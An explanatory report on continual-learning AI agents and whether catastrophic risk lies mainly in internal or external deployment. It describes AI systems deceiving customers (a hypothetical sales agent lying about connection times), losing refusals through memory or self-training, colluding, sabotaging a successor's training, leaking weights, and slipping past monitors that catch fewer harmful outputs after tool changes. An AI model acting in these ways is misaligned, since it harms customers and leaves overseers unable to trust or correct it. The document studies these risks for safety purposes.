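# Internal and external deployment of continual-learning AI agents: where the main catastrophic risk lies

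## What learning agents are and where a company can run them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, usually inside software that lets it run code, read files or use the web. Usually a developer trains the model, tests it, and then leaves it unchanged. A continual-learning agent ("learning agent" for short) changes in lasting ways while in use. It can get better at a job by doing it, as a new employee does, and it can pick up bad habits the same way.

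The company that builds such an agent can keep it for its own staff, release it to customers, or run one version internally and sell another. It matters in practice which setting carries more of the catastrophic risk, because most safeguards cover only one. For example, a test before release comes too late to prevent harm during the months when the developer's engineers were already using the agent, and a monitor on the developer's own network doesn't cover a copy on a customer's server.

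Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reviewed American and European rules and proposals for the most capable ("frontier") AI systems and found that they focus mainly on release to outside users. They attribute this to assumptions lawmakers inherited from product law: development ends before deployment begins, danger comes from use outside the company, and duties start when a product enters the market. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had already argued against "treating undeployed AI systems as completely safe" in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It thought testing before release was probably necessary, for instance to guard against criminals misusing a public model, but not sufficient. Learning adds a difficulty in both internal and external deployment, because the agent keeps changing after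 it passes the test.

### The parts of an agent that can change

A persistent update is a change that outlasts the session in which it happened. Five parts of an agent can hold one.

The weights are the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, that training adjusts. If a shop retrains its support assistant every night on the day's solved complaints, the assistant will answer tomorrow's customers differently, even if it has no other record of those complaints. The context window is the text the model can see while it works. It normally empties at the end of a session, so the agent loses what it learned there unless that information is carried into the next session. For example, a coding agent might start each morning with a summary of the day before.

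Memory sits outside the model, in files or databases that the agent reads and writes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a notes file named CLAUDE.md. If one session runs the tests with the wrong command, a line in that file giving the right one keeps later sessions from repeating the mistake. The surrounding software, or scaffold, calls the model and decides what happens between calls. An agent that keeps sending out wrong citations might add a step to the scaffold that checks each reference first. The agent uses tools to act. A bookkeeping agent, for example, might write and save a small script that turns one supplier's invoices into spreadsheet rows, then use it every month.

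A person can make any of these changes by hand, though slowly. Agents also vary in how well they learn. An agent that needs a thousand examples to absorb one lesson, or that loses an old skill with each new one, is still a learner, but a poor one. Skill loss is common when developers retrain weights on whatever experience comes in, and it is a large part of why they have not widely adopted the practice in frontier products.

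### What makes one learner riskier than another

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from 2026, separates learning agents along three lines, all of them matters of degree.

Updates are bounded if they can make the agent only so different from the version its developer tested, and unbounded if there is no such limit. The bound is fairly tight for a fixed model with a page of notes. The developer can still learn a good deal about the agent from the test results, and can restore the tested version by deleting the page. A developer has no such assurance with a model that retrains itself every night without limit, because after half a year the old test results no longer describe the agent in use.

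Updates are legible if people can read what the agent has learned, and opaque if they cannot. Text notes are usually legible and most weight changes are opaque, but researchers can sometimes interpret a weight change, and an agent can write more notes than anyone has time to read. Another weakness of text is that if everything an agent has learned is in files, the agent or anyone else can copy them and start a second agent with the same character, without stealing any weights.

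Finally, learned material can belong to one running copy of the agent or to many. A bad lesson in one user's notes spoils that user's work, but in a shared memory, which many copies read and write, it can reach all of them. Below, "spread" means the passing of an aim or behaviour between copies in this way.

Agents whose updates are unbounded, opaque and shared are the main concern. The developer has no text file to check for a changed aim, can't easily notice the change spreading between copies, and can't simply remove what the agent has learned when it has moved too far from the tested version.

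### What exists in late 2026

No frontier product on sale is known to be an agent of that kind. Commercial agents learn mostly through text: notes files, stored user preferences, and skill files, which are written instructions for a recurring task that the agent loads when needed. Most of this material belongs to one user or one project. There are exceptions. Cursor, a maker of programming software, has retrained its Composer model on data from live use as often as every five hours, although the company, not the agent, runs the training.

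Models still change their own weights mainly in research. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training examples and update instructions, which a conventional training procedure then applied. In November 2026, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in a blog post that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, edited 0.016% of a much smaller model's weights and raised the smaller model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

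Later the same month, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model edit itself without a stronger editor. They gave an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, alter and run) access to its own 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a workspace for running code. They blocked the usual training methods. In each session, the model could run itself up to 20 times. It looked for the cause of its failures, wrote new values into some weights, and compared the edited version with the original on the same problems. In the main series, software that the model could not access also tested each edit once on reserved problems, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit.

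In eight such sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%, on 490 problems the model had never seen, and fewer answers hit the length limit. Another edit gained 4.0 points. The gain was 1.1 points under an earlier procedure without the reserved check.

The experiment falls well short of on-the-job learning. Every session started again from the original weights, so gains did not accumulate, and the model edited itself in a separate exercise rather than during ordinary work. Fan and colleagues tested one model family, mainly on maths. Among its smaller models, the one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves. The Rio Times, in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), reported on 26 November that the paper had not been peer reviewed and that the newspaper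 had found no independent replication. Still, the experiment shows that a mid-sized open model can usefully alter itself in a few hours on a single graphics processor, so a great many people could use the technique.

Each edit is a short program that a person can read and undo. The best one added 0.5 to a single kind of setting across many layers of the model, but nobody can tell from reading it how the model will behave on tasks outside the test. Fan and colleagues ask that a person confirm every self-made model before use, after it has been evaluated for safety as well as task performance.

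As of 2026, the direct evidence covers agents that keep notes, plus a few laboratory results on agents that update their weights. Claims about strong learners with unbounded, opaque and shared updates are inferences from that evidence, whether the deployment is internal or external.

### Inside, outside and the cases between

Internal deployment is operational use of an AI system only within the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper distinguish this from development, when engineers are still building the system. Once the system performs tasks and produces value for the company, it is deployed, even if no customer knows about it. External deployment means making a system available to customers, partners or the public. Trusted-partner access is external deployment limited to a few vetted organisations, such as a cancer institute that works with the agent on a hard research problem.

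*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) predicts that developers will first use their most advanced future systems inside their own companies. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that exclusive internal use can be temporary or last for a system's whole life.

The two settings also differ in safeguards, permissions and outside scrutiny. According to Kwon and Casper, systems on sale come with refusal training, content filters and metered access, and customers, journalists and competitors may notice when they misbehave. Inside the company, staff may use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. The agent may be able to change code, start training runs and use other AI systems, and outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose.

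Pistillo compares several definitions of internal deployment, which differ on borderline cases. Meta restricts the term to models available only to its own personnel, while the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also allows for use by a few outside experts whom the company approves. A workable test is to ask whose machines the agent can access and who can switch it off. Three cases show how well this test works.

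An agent under evaluation is not yet in operational use, so strictly it is still in development. But it already runs and acts, and it could escape from the systems on which it is tested. When those systems are the developer's, any harm resembles the harm of internal deployment and should be classed with it. When an outside evaluator runs the agent, the situation is closer to trusted-partner access, although Californian law does not treat access mainly for evaluation as deployment. A learning agent may also keep what it learned during the test unless someone erases it.

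When a contractor logs in to the developer's network and works under the developer's permissions, the use is internal, as it would be for an employee. If the contractor's firm runs the agent on its own systems for its own business, that is external deployment with one customer.

A downloadable model fits the scheme worst. Publishing it is a single act of external deployment, after which the developer cannot see the copies, limit their updates or recall them. A bank that downloads the model and uses it only in its own offices may call this internal use, but it counts as external because the bank did not develop the model. If the bank lets the model learn without bounds, the original developer's tests do not cover the result. The university researchers who ran the weight-editing experiment were in the same position, since they had another organisation's published model change itself.

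### What counts as a catastrophe

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, provides a usable threshold for catastrophic risk. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to everything a developer does with a frontier model, from "development" and "storage" to "use" and "deployment". The risk is catastrophic if there is a significant, foreseeable chance that one of these activities will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in destroying or damaging property worth more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

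The statute excludes model output that repeats information already available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

This definition is useful for comparing the two settings because "use" covers work inside the company as well as release. The threshold is a minimum, and much of the literature on loss of control concerns far larger harms. The definition is awkward to apply when an internal agent quietly plants a harmful aim in its successor, which may cause no deaths or damage at the time. The deaths or losses come later, in an incident that involves a different agent, and anyone who starts from incidents has to trace the cause back to the first agent.

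### The conjecture that the strongest learners will stay inside

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also suggests that companies will keep agents with unbounded updates mostly internal, giving outside access only to highly trusted partners with complex research problems. The public would get snapshots, which are frozen copies of the learning agent that the developer can test like any ordinary model. Each new snapshot would replace the last, and they would come out about as fast as the developer can test them thoroughly.

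Unbounded, opaque updates are dangerous enough to give developers reason not to sell agents that learn this way, and agents with bounded, readable updates may do most office work well enough. The hardest problems, such as open questions in mathematics or cancer research, may still need an unbounded learner, so a company has reason to build one even if it doesn't sell it.

The forecast rests on two explicit assumptions. Developers of open-weight models put no competitive pressure on companies to deploy unbounded learners in the wild, and regulators put no pressure on companies to avoid a large gap between the internal agent and the released one. The first assumption looks shaky because the essay itself expects open-weight developers to release unbounded learners once continual learning is widespread. It could still hold if bounded agents perform nearly as well, since a free unbounded rival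 would then take few customers. If the difference in ability is large, companies have an incentive to release unbounded learners too. The essay presents the whole scenario only as plausible, says its likelihood is uncertain, and calls for further work on whether the risk will arise mainly from internal or external deployment.

They also sent a questionnaire on learning agents to AI safety researchers, and ten replied. Five agreed to be named, including Nikola Jurkovic of METR and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Four asked for anonymity, and one asked that their answers not be published. Respondents could skip questions, so the number of answers varies by question.

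The replies differed widely. All respondents fell on the same side of the midpoint on only three of 18 numerical questions, and on one of those they agreed that more conceptual research would be valuable. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Five of seven respondents gave less than a 50% chance of widespread learning agents within three years, but four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI systems (those able to do the work behind most of the world's jobs or wages) will be learning agents. Eight of nine expected learning agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected early transformative ones to drift significantly as a result.

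The survey had only seven respondents, so one changed answer moves a result by 14 percentage points, and its writers describe it as fairly low-effort. It is best read as a sign that informed people have not settled these questions. Only two comments in the published results bear on the conjecture, and they point in opposite directions. One respondent suspected that agents inside the companies may already share a good deal of learned material through code and skill files. Another thought that further gains in capability might eventually require broad deployment in society, which would put a company at a disadvantage if it kept its best learning agent internal.

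### How to compare the pathways

A pathway here means a chain of events that leads from a learning agent to a catastrophe. Its risk is the product of four factors:

Risk = P(harmful aim) × P(access and ability, given the aim) × P(not stopped in time, given both) × size of the harm

The agent may have acquired the aim through drift, which is a change in behaviour or aims that learning causes and the developer did not intend. A person may also have supplied it, such as a customer planning an attack or an employee misusing an internal agent for their own purposes. Access is what the agent can reach, and ability is what it can do there. "Not stopped in time" covers monitoring, human review, shutdown, and the defences of those the agent could harm.

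Because the factors multiply, an argument about one of them rarely settles the comparison. In an invented example, an internal agent has a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful aim, a 1 in 2 chance of sufficient access and a 1 in 5 chance of going unstopped, so its chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. An agent in public use has a higher chance of a harmful aim, 1 in 20, but only a 1 in 50 chance of sufficient access and a 1 in 10 chance of going unstopped, so its chance is 1 in 10,000. The internal agent is therefore ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe, but if a catastrophe caused by the public agent would do ten times as much harm, the expected harm from the two would be equal.

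The risk from running many copies of an agent depends partly on whether they share what they learn. If a thousand copies learn separately, their small chances of failing are roughly independent, and most failures would stay local. If they learn from one shared memory, they may all fail together. Adding up their separate chances would then overstate how often failures happen and understate how bad they are.

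One can classify a harm by where the dangerous trait arose or by where the agent was running when it did the damage, and these can be different places.

| | The agent runs inside the developer | The agent runs outside |
|---|---|---|
| The trait arose inside | An agent drifts during months of research work and sabotages the training of its successor | A snapshot of the drifted agent goes on sale and attacks a customer's network |
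| The trait arose outside | Lessons pooled from customers' sessions change the copies that staff use, and one of them leaks the weights | A customer's agent learns fraud on the job and practises it there |

If an agent drifts while working inside the company and a snapshot of it later attacks a customer, the failure is internal by origin and external by location. The company might have prevented it by detecting the drift during internal use or by testing the snapshot better before selling it. A stolen agent is also internal by origin and external by location, because the thief runs its weights on machines outside the company, although the developer never released it.

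## How learning on the job can change an agent's behaviour

An agent that passed its developer's tests can still pick up a harmful aim or a dangerous habit while it works. The job may reward bad behaviour, new learning may overwrite old safety training, or the agent may reason about its goals and retain its conclusions. Any of these can happen inside the developer's company or at a customer's site.

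### Rewards that nobody screened

Before release, a developer chooses what its model practises on. The developer can remove a training task that rewards cheating and add examples of honest behaviour. After deployment, what the agent practises depends on its job. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats this as a further phase of training with a new objective, doing well at that job. The agent tries something, a customer or a piece of software responds, and the agent stores or trains on whatever went well, so if a misleading answer went well, it gives more misleading answers.

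The essay compares this with people, who can become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative after years in sales. Work inside an AI company can create similar incentives. If an agent's score depends on whether its code passes the tests, weakening a test can earn the same score as fixing the bug.

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses ordinary interactions to update an agent's weights. After each action, a second model looks at what came next, such as the user's reply or an error message, and votes on whether the action was good, bad or neutral. A user who asks the same question again counts as dissatisfied. If the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the second model condenses it into a hint. Training then pushes the agent towards the answers it would give if it had been shown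 the hint. In simulations, the agent adapted to each user's preferences within about ten sessions.

The votes reflect whether the user seems satisfied, but a satisfied user may want something harmful or may not know that the agent misled them. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, for example, one simulated user was a student who wanted finished homework without obvious signs of AI use.

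El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how such incentives affect two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated audiences chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the chosen ones. They then compared each trained model with its original on harmful behaviours such as misrepresenting a product or inventing news. The trained model showed more of the harmful behaviour in 18 of 20 comparisons, despite instructions to be truthful.

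The absolute changes were mostly small. Under one training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its sales barely improved. Llama's pitches succeeded clearly more often after the same training, yet its misrepresentation rate rose only from 2.28% to 2.41%. Llama also invented less news after training on social media. Commercial pressure made these models somewhat less honest on the whole, but larger gains in sales did not come with larger increases in deception.

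### One sales agent, two ways of learning

Suppose an agent sells home broadband by chat and is scored on the number of contracts signed. Connection takes three weeks. At first the agent tells every customer this, and some leave.

A sales agent that learns through notes might write ordinary sales advice after a few days, such as "Customers lose interest when I mention the three-week wait. Start with the price." By the twentieth update, its notes include "Mention the wait only if asked", and by the sixtieth, "If asked, say connection is usually quick." Later the agent writes a general rule against volunteering drawbacks and also stops mentioning the cancellation fee.

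A reviewer who opens the agent's notes file can read the lie in plain words, see when it appeared, and delete it. Deleting the whole file restores the agent to its tested state, unless the agent has copied the lesson into a skill file or script. But the reviewer has to read the file in time, and the early notes give little cause for alarm.

Suppose the company instead retrains the agent's weights every night on the chats that ended in a sale. The agent becomes slightly less likely to mention the wait. After 20 nights it rarely does, and after 60 it tells people that connection is quick. It never writes down a lesson, so the reviewer has no file to check.

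The reviewer can still read the training chats or question the agent about connection times, but must first suspect that connection times are the problem. Reading chats at random would not help much, because at the rates El and Zou measured for Qwen, someone reading 200 pitches would expect to find about two misleading ones before training and about three after.

Undoing the damage is harder too. The company can restore an earlier copy of the weights if it kept one, but it then loses the useful product knowledge the agent has gained since. It also may not know how far back to go, because the agent began to lie gradually, over many nights.

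Slow change can also go undetected if a test compares each version only with the one before. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which each update removes 1% of an agent's remaining compliance with safety rules, so 50 updates remove about 40% (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). The 1% is an illustration, not a measured rate, although a self-training experiment described below did find a gradual decline. A developer could catch a steady loss by comparing every version with the one it originally tested.

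Drift can also be sudden. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent with a memory. The agent's behaviour was stable for more than 50 rounds, until it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety score had fallen sharply. If reviews are monthly, an agent could act on a change like this long before anyone notices.

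### Whether a bad lesson stays on the job

A sales agent that misleads customers about connection times might also start to behave badly in other ways. Research on "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training leads to broad bad behaviour, gives some reason to worry about this. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on narrow sets of unsafe examples, such as insecure computer code, and the models then behaved harmfully or deceptively on unrelated tasks. El and Zou, who summarise this research, also cite a finding by Turner and colleagues that training a very small set of added weights can cause the effect.

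Betley's team chose the bad examples on purpose, as Shao and colleagues point out, whereas a working agent learns from whatever its job produces. The result therefore shows how widely a bad lesson can affect a model's behaviour, but not how often a model would learn one from ordinary work. El and Zou looked for misbehaviour only in the kinds of message their models had trained on, so their experiment didn't test whether a model trained to sell would also mislead its managers.

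How widely an agent's lessons generalise affects where the risk lies. An agent that learns to deceive customers while selling broadband harms only those customers if the lesson stays narrow. If the lesson generalises, the agent could also become dishonest about its own work, and its owner could no longer trust its reports.

### New learning over old safety training

A model's habit of refusing dangerous requests is stored in the same weights that later training changes. Training on a new task adjusts the weights to improve the agent's score on that task. If the score doesn't measure refusals, training can weaken the habit without lowering the score. This is a case of the skill loss mentioned in the previous section, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The talk abstract *What happens after we solve continual learning?* connects this forgetting with safety and notes that many alignment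 techniques assume a single base model that stays fixed.

Shao and colleagues tested several models that had trained themselves. One method, Absolute Zero, has a model invent coding problems and learn from solving them. Every model became less safe, even though the researchers found nothing explicitly harmful in the practice material. They then repeated the training on two models, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety fell gradually over 200 steps. Some of the models were base models, which usually haven't yet had most of their safety training and so had less to lose.

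SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and trains on its own recent failures, is a clearer case. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing sites. It is hard to tell from such tests whether training erased the old caution or added a stronger habit of going ahead. Either way, the developer would have to retrain the agent or restore an old copy to get the caution back.

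An agent's notes can override its safety training while it is reading them, even though they cannot change its weights. The memory experiments described below show this happening.

### Reflection on goals

An agent can also change by reasoning about its goals. Suppose an agent buys supplies for a hospital and has instructions to help its manager and to be honest. The manager asks it to tell a supplier, falsely, that a rival has offered a lower price. The agent reasons that helping the manager matters more than honesty when the savings go to patients, and it saves that as a rule to use in its next negotiation.

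*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives other reasons to expect such reflection. Developers may encourage it. Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have, that it hopes Claude will endorse those values after careful thought. Agents will also face situations where nobody has worked out what people would want. Finally, a change in factual or philosophical beliefs can change values. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and argued that it therefore makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future while ignoring other people's.

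The main worry in the essay is value systematization, Richard Ngo's term for an agent coming to treat its old values as examples of simpler and broader ones. People do this when they move from ordinary moral intuitions to utilitarianism, the view that total welfare is what matters. This can improve their values, for example by making them care more about animals, but it can also lead to monstrous conclusions, such as that killing everyone is the surest way to end suffering.

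One objection is that an agent may reflect on how to do a task without asking whether the task is worth doing, and that developers can train it not to question its instructions. The essay replies that planning already requires an agent to ask whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so the agent will have the habit of questioning goals. It concedes that this habit may not extend to the agent's highest goals. Most respondents to the survey in the previous section also expected agents to reflect, but fewer than half expected significant drift as a result. The case for drift through reflection is an argument by analogy with people, and none of the experiments below tests it.

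### What the experiments measured

Three further studies followed agents that learn through text or tools. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a running record of their past choices and rewards. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents memories of harmless tasks. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) let personal assistants rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. The table lists some of their results alongside those of Shao and colleagues and of El and Zou.

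| Study and model | What changed | Measure | Before or without updates | After updates | Closest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Memory | Refuses to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | Company engineering |
| Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B | Scaffold | Refuses to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | Company engineering |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Memory | Carries out harmful web tasks | 37% | 50% | Public use |
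| Zhao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Memory | Carries out harmful web tasks | 17% | 23% | Public use |
| Das and colleagues, three models | Instructions, memory or tools | Fails a safety test | 24.3% | 32.2% | Public use |
| Han and colleagues, Qwen3-4B trained to use a tool | Record of rewards | Uses the tool on hard maths problems | 57.3% | 17.2% | Neither |
| El and Zou, Qwen3-8B | Weights | Misrepresents a product | 0.91% | 1.43% | Public use |

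After Shao and colleagues' coding agent built up a memory of fixing ordinary software bugs, it refused far fewer requests for malicious code. In the scaffold experiment, software searched for the arrangement of steps that solved the most coding problems. The winning arrangement generated three answers and combined them, favouring the most detailed. For a harmful request, this could favour working malware over a harmless imitation.

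Zhao and colleagues let agents build up memories from harmless web browsing, then gave them harmful requests. All seven models tested became less safe. Memories of finished tasks show an agent how to proceed but seldom when to stop. To check that longer prompts were not the cause, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of equal length, and the models' safety stayed close to its original level.

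Part of the decline, though, came from a gain in skill. The researchers also ran a household simulation and examined cases where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its commands correctly. The agent's earlier formatting errors had prevented harm, but such errors offer little protection if the agent keeps improving.

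Das and colleagues gave their assistants 89 files about a fictional user, including emails, bank records and medical appointments. After the assistants had done a run of ordinary tasks, the researchers stopped them from learning further and tested them. One assistant had built a tool that hid private details only if that option was switched on, when it should have hidden them by default.

*SEABench* reports that updated agents failed 43.9% of 720 tests that agents without updates all passed, but the researchers had searched for tests of that kind. The table therefore uses the results from every test the search tried: 1,105 failures in 3,435 attempts with updates, against 833 without. This comparison probably still overstates the effect in ordinary use, because the search kept rewriting tests to make the updated agent fail.

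In a maths experiment by Han and colleagues, an agent learned a habit from easy problems and wrongly applied it to hard ones. The researchers had trained the model to use a coding tool. After they showed it up to five easy problems that didn't require the tool, it largely stopped using the tool on hard problems too, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The change also lowered the agent's own score. A correct answer to a hard problem added 5.0 units, and using the tool subtracted 0.5 units more than working without it. Using the tool less often raised the score by an average of about 0.2 units per problem, but the drop in accuracy lowered it by about 0.7.

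In another of their experiments, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, and all could see the results. Collusion became more common when it needed only two or four participants to succeed. When it needed six or eight, early attempts failed and the rate fell, often nearly to zero by the third round. So experience can encourage bad behaviour, but it can also correct that behaviour when it isn't rewarded.

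In these experiments, agents became less cautious and applied useful rules in situations where they didn't fit, but none formed a lasting plan to harm anyone. In terms of the formula in the previous section, the experiments are better evidence that an agent will go along with someone else's harmful aim than that it will form its own.

Refusals matter most when strangers are making the requests, so these results are more relevant to external deployment, even though Shao and colleagues' coding agent, which shows the largest fall in refusals in the table, did the most company-like work. Inside a developer, where some staff already use versions that refuse nothing, the bigger questions are whether an agent would sabotage research or deceive its supervisors, which these experiments didn't measure.

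### Remedies and benefits

The easiest remedy that has been tested is to instruct the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions. When Shao and colleagues gave their coding agent this instruction, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In a set of short cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the same kind of instruction reduced unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. The models had made no unsafe choices in these cases without the memories, so deleting the memory would have worked better, but it would also have removed everything useful in it.

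Zhao and colleagues found that adding memories of refusals largely stopped the rise in harmful behaviour, but also led the agents to turn down harmless tasks. That is a serious drawback in a commercial product, because customers will notice the refusals long before any gain in safety.

A monitor can also read the agent's reasoning before it acts. Das and colleagues' monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its own instructions or memory, but only 55% when the agent had changed its tools. Once a tool contains a flaw, the agent can use that tool without any suspicious reasoning. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool for flaws and having another model check it whenever the agent reuses it for a new purpose, but they haven't tested this.

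For agents that change their weights, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes repeated character training, which is meant to give a model stable values and personality. The agent would get a little of this training every day before going back to work. In the nearest test, Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model a single round of safety training, and its safety score rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. The proposal could still work, because daily training is a stronger treatment than a single round after the damage.

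Bounded updates have some experimental support. El and Zou report that Kaczér and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour, but that the penalty also made the model perform worse. Developers would therefore have a commercial reason to loosen the bound, especially if a rival had already done so.

Reversible updates are still a proposal. The essay describes a procedure in which the agent learns from an output only after a monitor approves it. If the monitor rejects the output, the agent tries again. According to the essay, this should reduce capability only slightly. The procedure would have caught the broadband agent's lie only if the monitor had access to the true connection time of three weeks, because the lie otherwise looks like any other sales chat.

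Continual learning could also make agents safer. A developer that finds a fault could retrain the agent to correct it within hours, which may be a more lasting fix than adding another line to its instructions. Readable memories give monitors more to inspect, and an agent that remembers what it did can explain its actions more fully, provided it is honest. These benefits are still theoretical, and the essay itself raises the concern that a method that teaches new skills quickly may not teach good values equally well.

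Most of these remedies require access to the agent's memory, reasoning or saved copies. A developer has that access on its own machines and can keep it when running the agent for customers, but not when customers download the model.

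## How competition decides where learning agents run

A company that has built a learning agent can use it for its own research, sell access to it, or do both. It has limited computing power to divide between the two, and competition from rivals limits how long it can delay either one.

### Reasons to keep a learner inside

An AI company could get the most value from a strong learner by using it as a researcher. Anthropic says it is "strongly incentivized" to have its models replace as much of its technical staff's skill and judgement as possible, because people with that skill and judgement are scarce. A reader quotes the passage in the comments on *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the company's August 2026 risk report.

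*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a strategic reason for companies to use their strongest systems internally first, and perhaps never release some of them. An agent that does AI research helps to build a better agent, which then does better research. A company with such an agent might gain more from a month of internal use than from a month of sales, and rivals who see only its public products might not notice it pulling ahead.

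Learning adds to this incentive. After six months of working on a company's code, an agent knows which experiments failed and why. That knowledge is valuable to the company but mostly useless to a customer.

Whether internal use pays depends on how much a lead over competitors is worth to the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can run 1,000 copies of an agent and rent them all out for a total of $20 million a month. Using them all internally for three months costs $60 million in lost sales. If their work brings the next model forward by one month, that month must be worth more than $60 million for the company to come out ahead.

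Serving the public also takes far more computing power than serving a few thousand staff. In draft announcements that leaked in March 2026, Anthropic called its Mythos model "very expensive for us to serve" and promised to make it more efficient before general release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Such costs usually delay a release rather than prevent it. By September, Anthropic was selling a successor that matched or beat Mythos on agentic coding tests at about half the cost per task.

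Agents that update their weights also cost more to run if every customer needs a separate version. A server normally loads one model and uses it to answer many customers at once. If each customer's agent has its own weights, the server has to hold many models in fast memory or keep swapping them. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes, so separate models for 1,000 customers would take up 54 terabytes. Storing each customer's changes as an add-on 1% of the model's size would reduce that to about half a terabyte. Notes take up almost no space. The company could also train one shared model on everyone's work, which is cheaper to run but could leak one customer's secrets to another.

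The developer also has secrets to protect, because anyone with access to a model can record its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't consider distillation alone a serious commercial threat, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). He worries more that a distilled copy would have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

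Research methods may be a more important secret. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into them to protect its algorithms. An agent that learned on the job there would carry some of those methods in its notes or weights. Anthropic would have to remove them before selling a copy of the agent, which is easy with notes but hard with weights.

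Liability also gives developers a reason to keep learning agents in-house. If an agent keeps learning at a customer's site and then causes a loss, the developer may be liable for behaviour that didn't exist when it tested the agent. Selling a frozen snapshot reduces that uncertainty.

### Reasons to release one

Sales pay for the research, and investors expect those sales. In March 2026 The Decoder wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI would probably time their strongest releases to suit their planned stock-market listings. Anthropic has since listed. Some employees of the two companies fear that management will put profits before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, which summarises reporting by Axios.

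Competition makes it expensive for a company to delay a product. Mathur reports that Amodei called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a rival will have an equally good product in three months, a company that delays its own by four months loses the whole period in which it could have charged extra. Companies sometimes accept such losses. Anthropic, for example, held back wide access to Mythos for four months while it built safeguards.

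Release also gives agents experience that a company can't get from its own work. AI developers write a lot of software, but they don't process insurance claims or schedule hospital staff, so an agent used only internally gets little practice at those jobs. Cursor's frequent retraining of its Composer model on live use is a small example of customers supplying practice. The need for such experience is probably the best argument for the view of one respondent to the survey described earlier that further gains in capability may need broad deployment.

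It conflicts with Apollo's argument less directly than it first appears to. An AI company produces plenty of experience of AI research, so an internal agent could get much better at that work without any customers. The two views differ on whether better AI research can make up for a lack of experience in other jobs. If a better AI researcher can design models that learn other jobs from a few examples, the company can keep its agent internal for a long time and catch up in fields such as insurance later. If every job needs long practice, a rival that released its learner early will have experience that internal research can't replace. Nobody has tested this with a strong learner. A company unsure of the answer could hire experts, build simulated workplaces, or send the agent to a few trusted partners.

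Customers also want agents that learn. A law firm, for example, doesn't want to correct the same citation mistakes every day. But an agent can meet that demand by keeping a notes file, so the demand isn't yet a reason to sell agents that change their weights.

Companies can also sell the same model on different terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two have identical weights. Fable is on general sale with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. A developer could offer a learning agent in the same way, with bounded updates for the public and unbounded updates for a few partners.

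### Anthropic's Model 2

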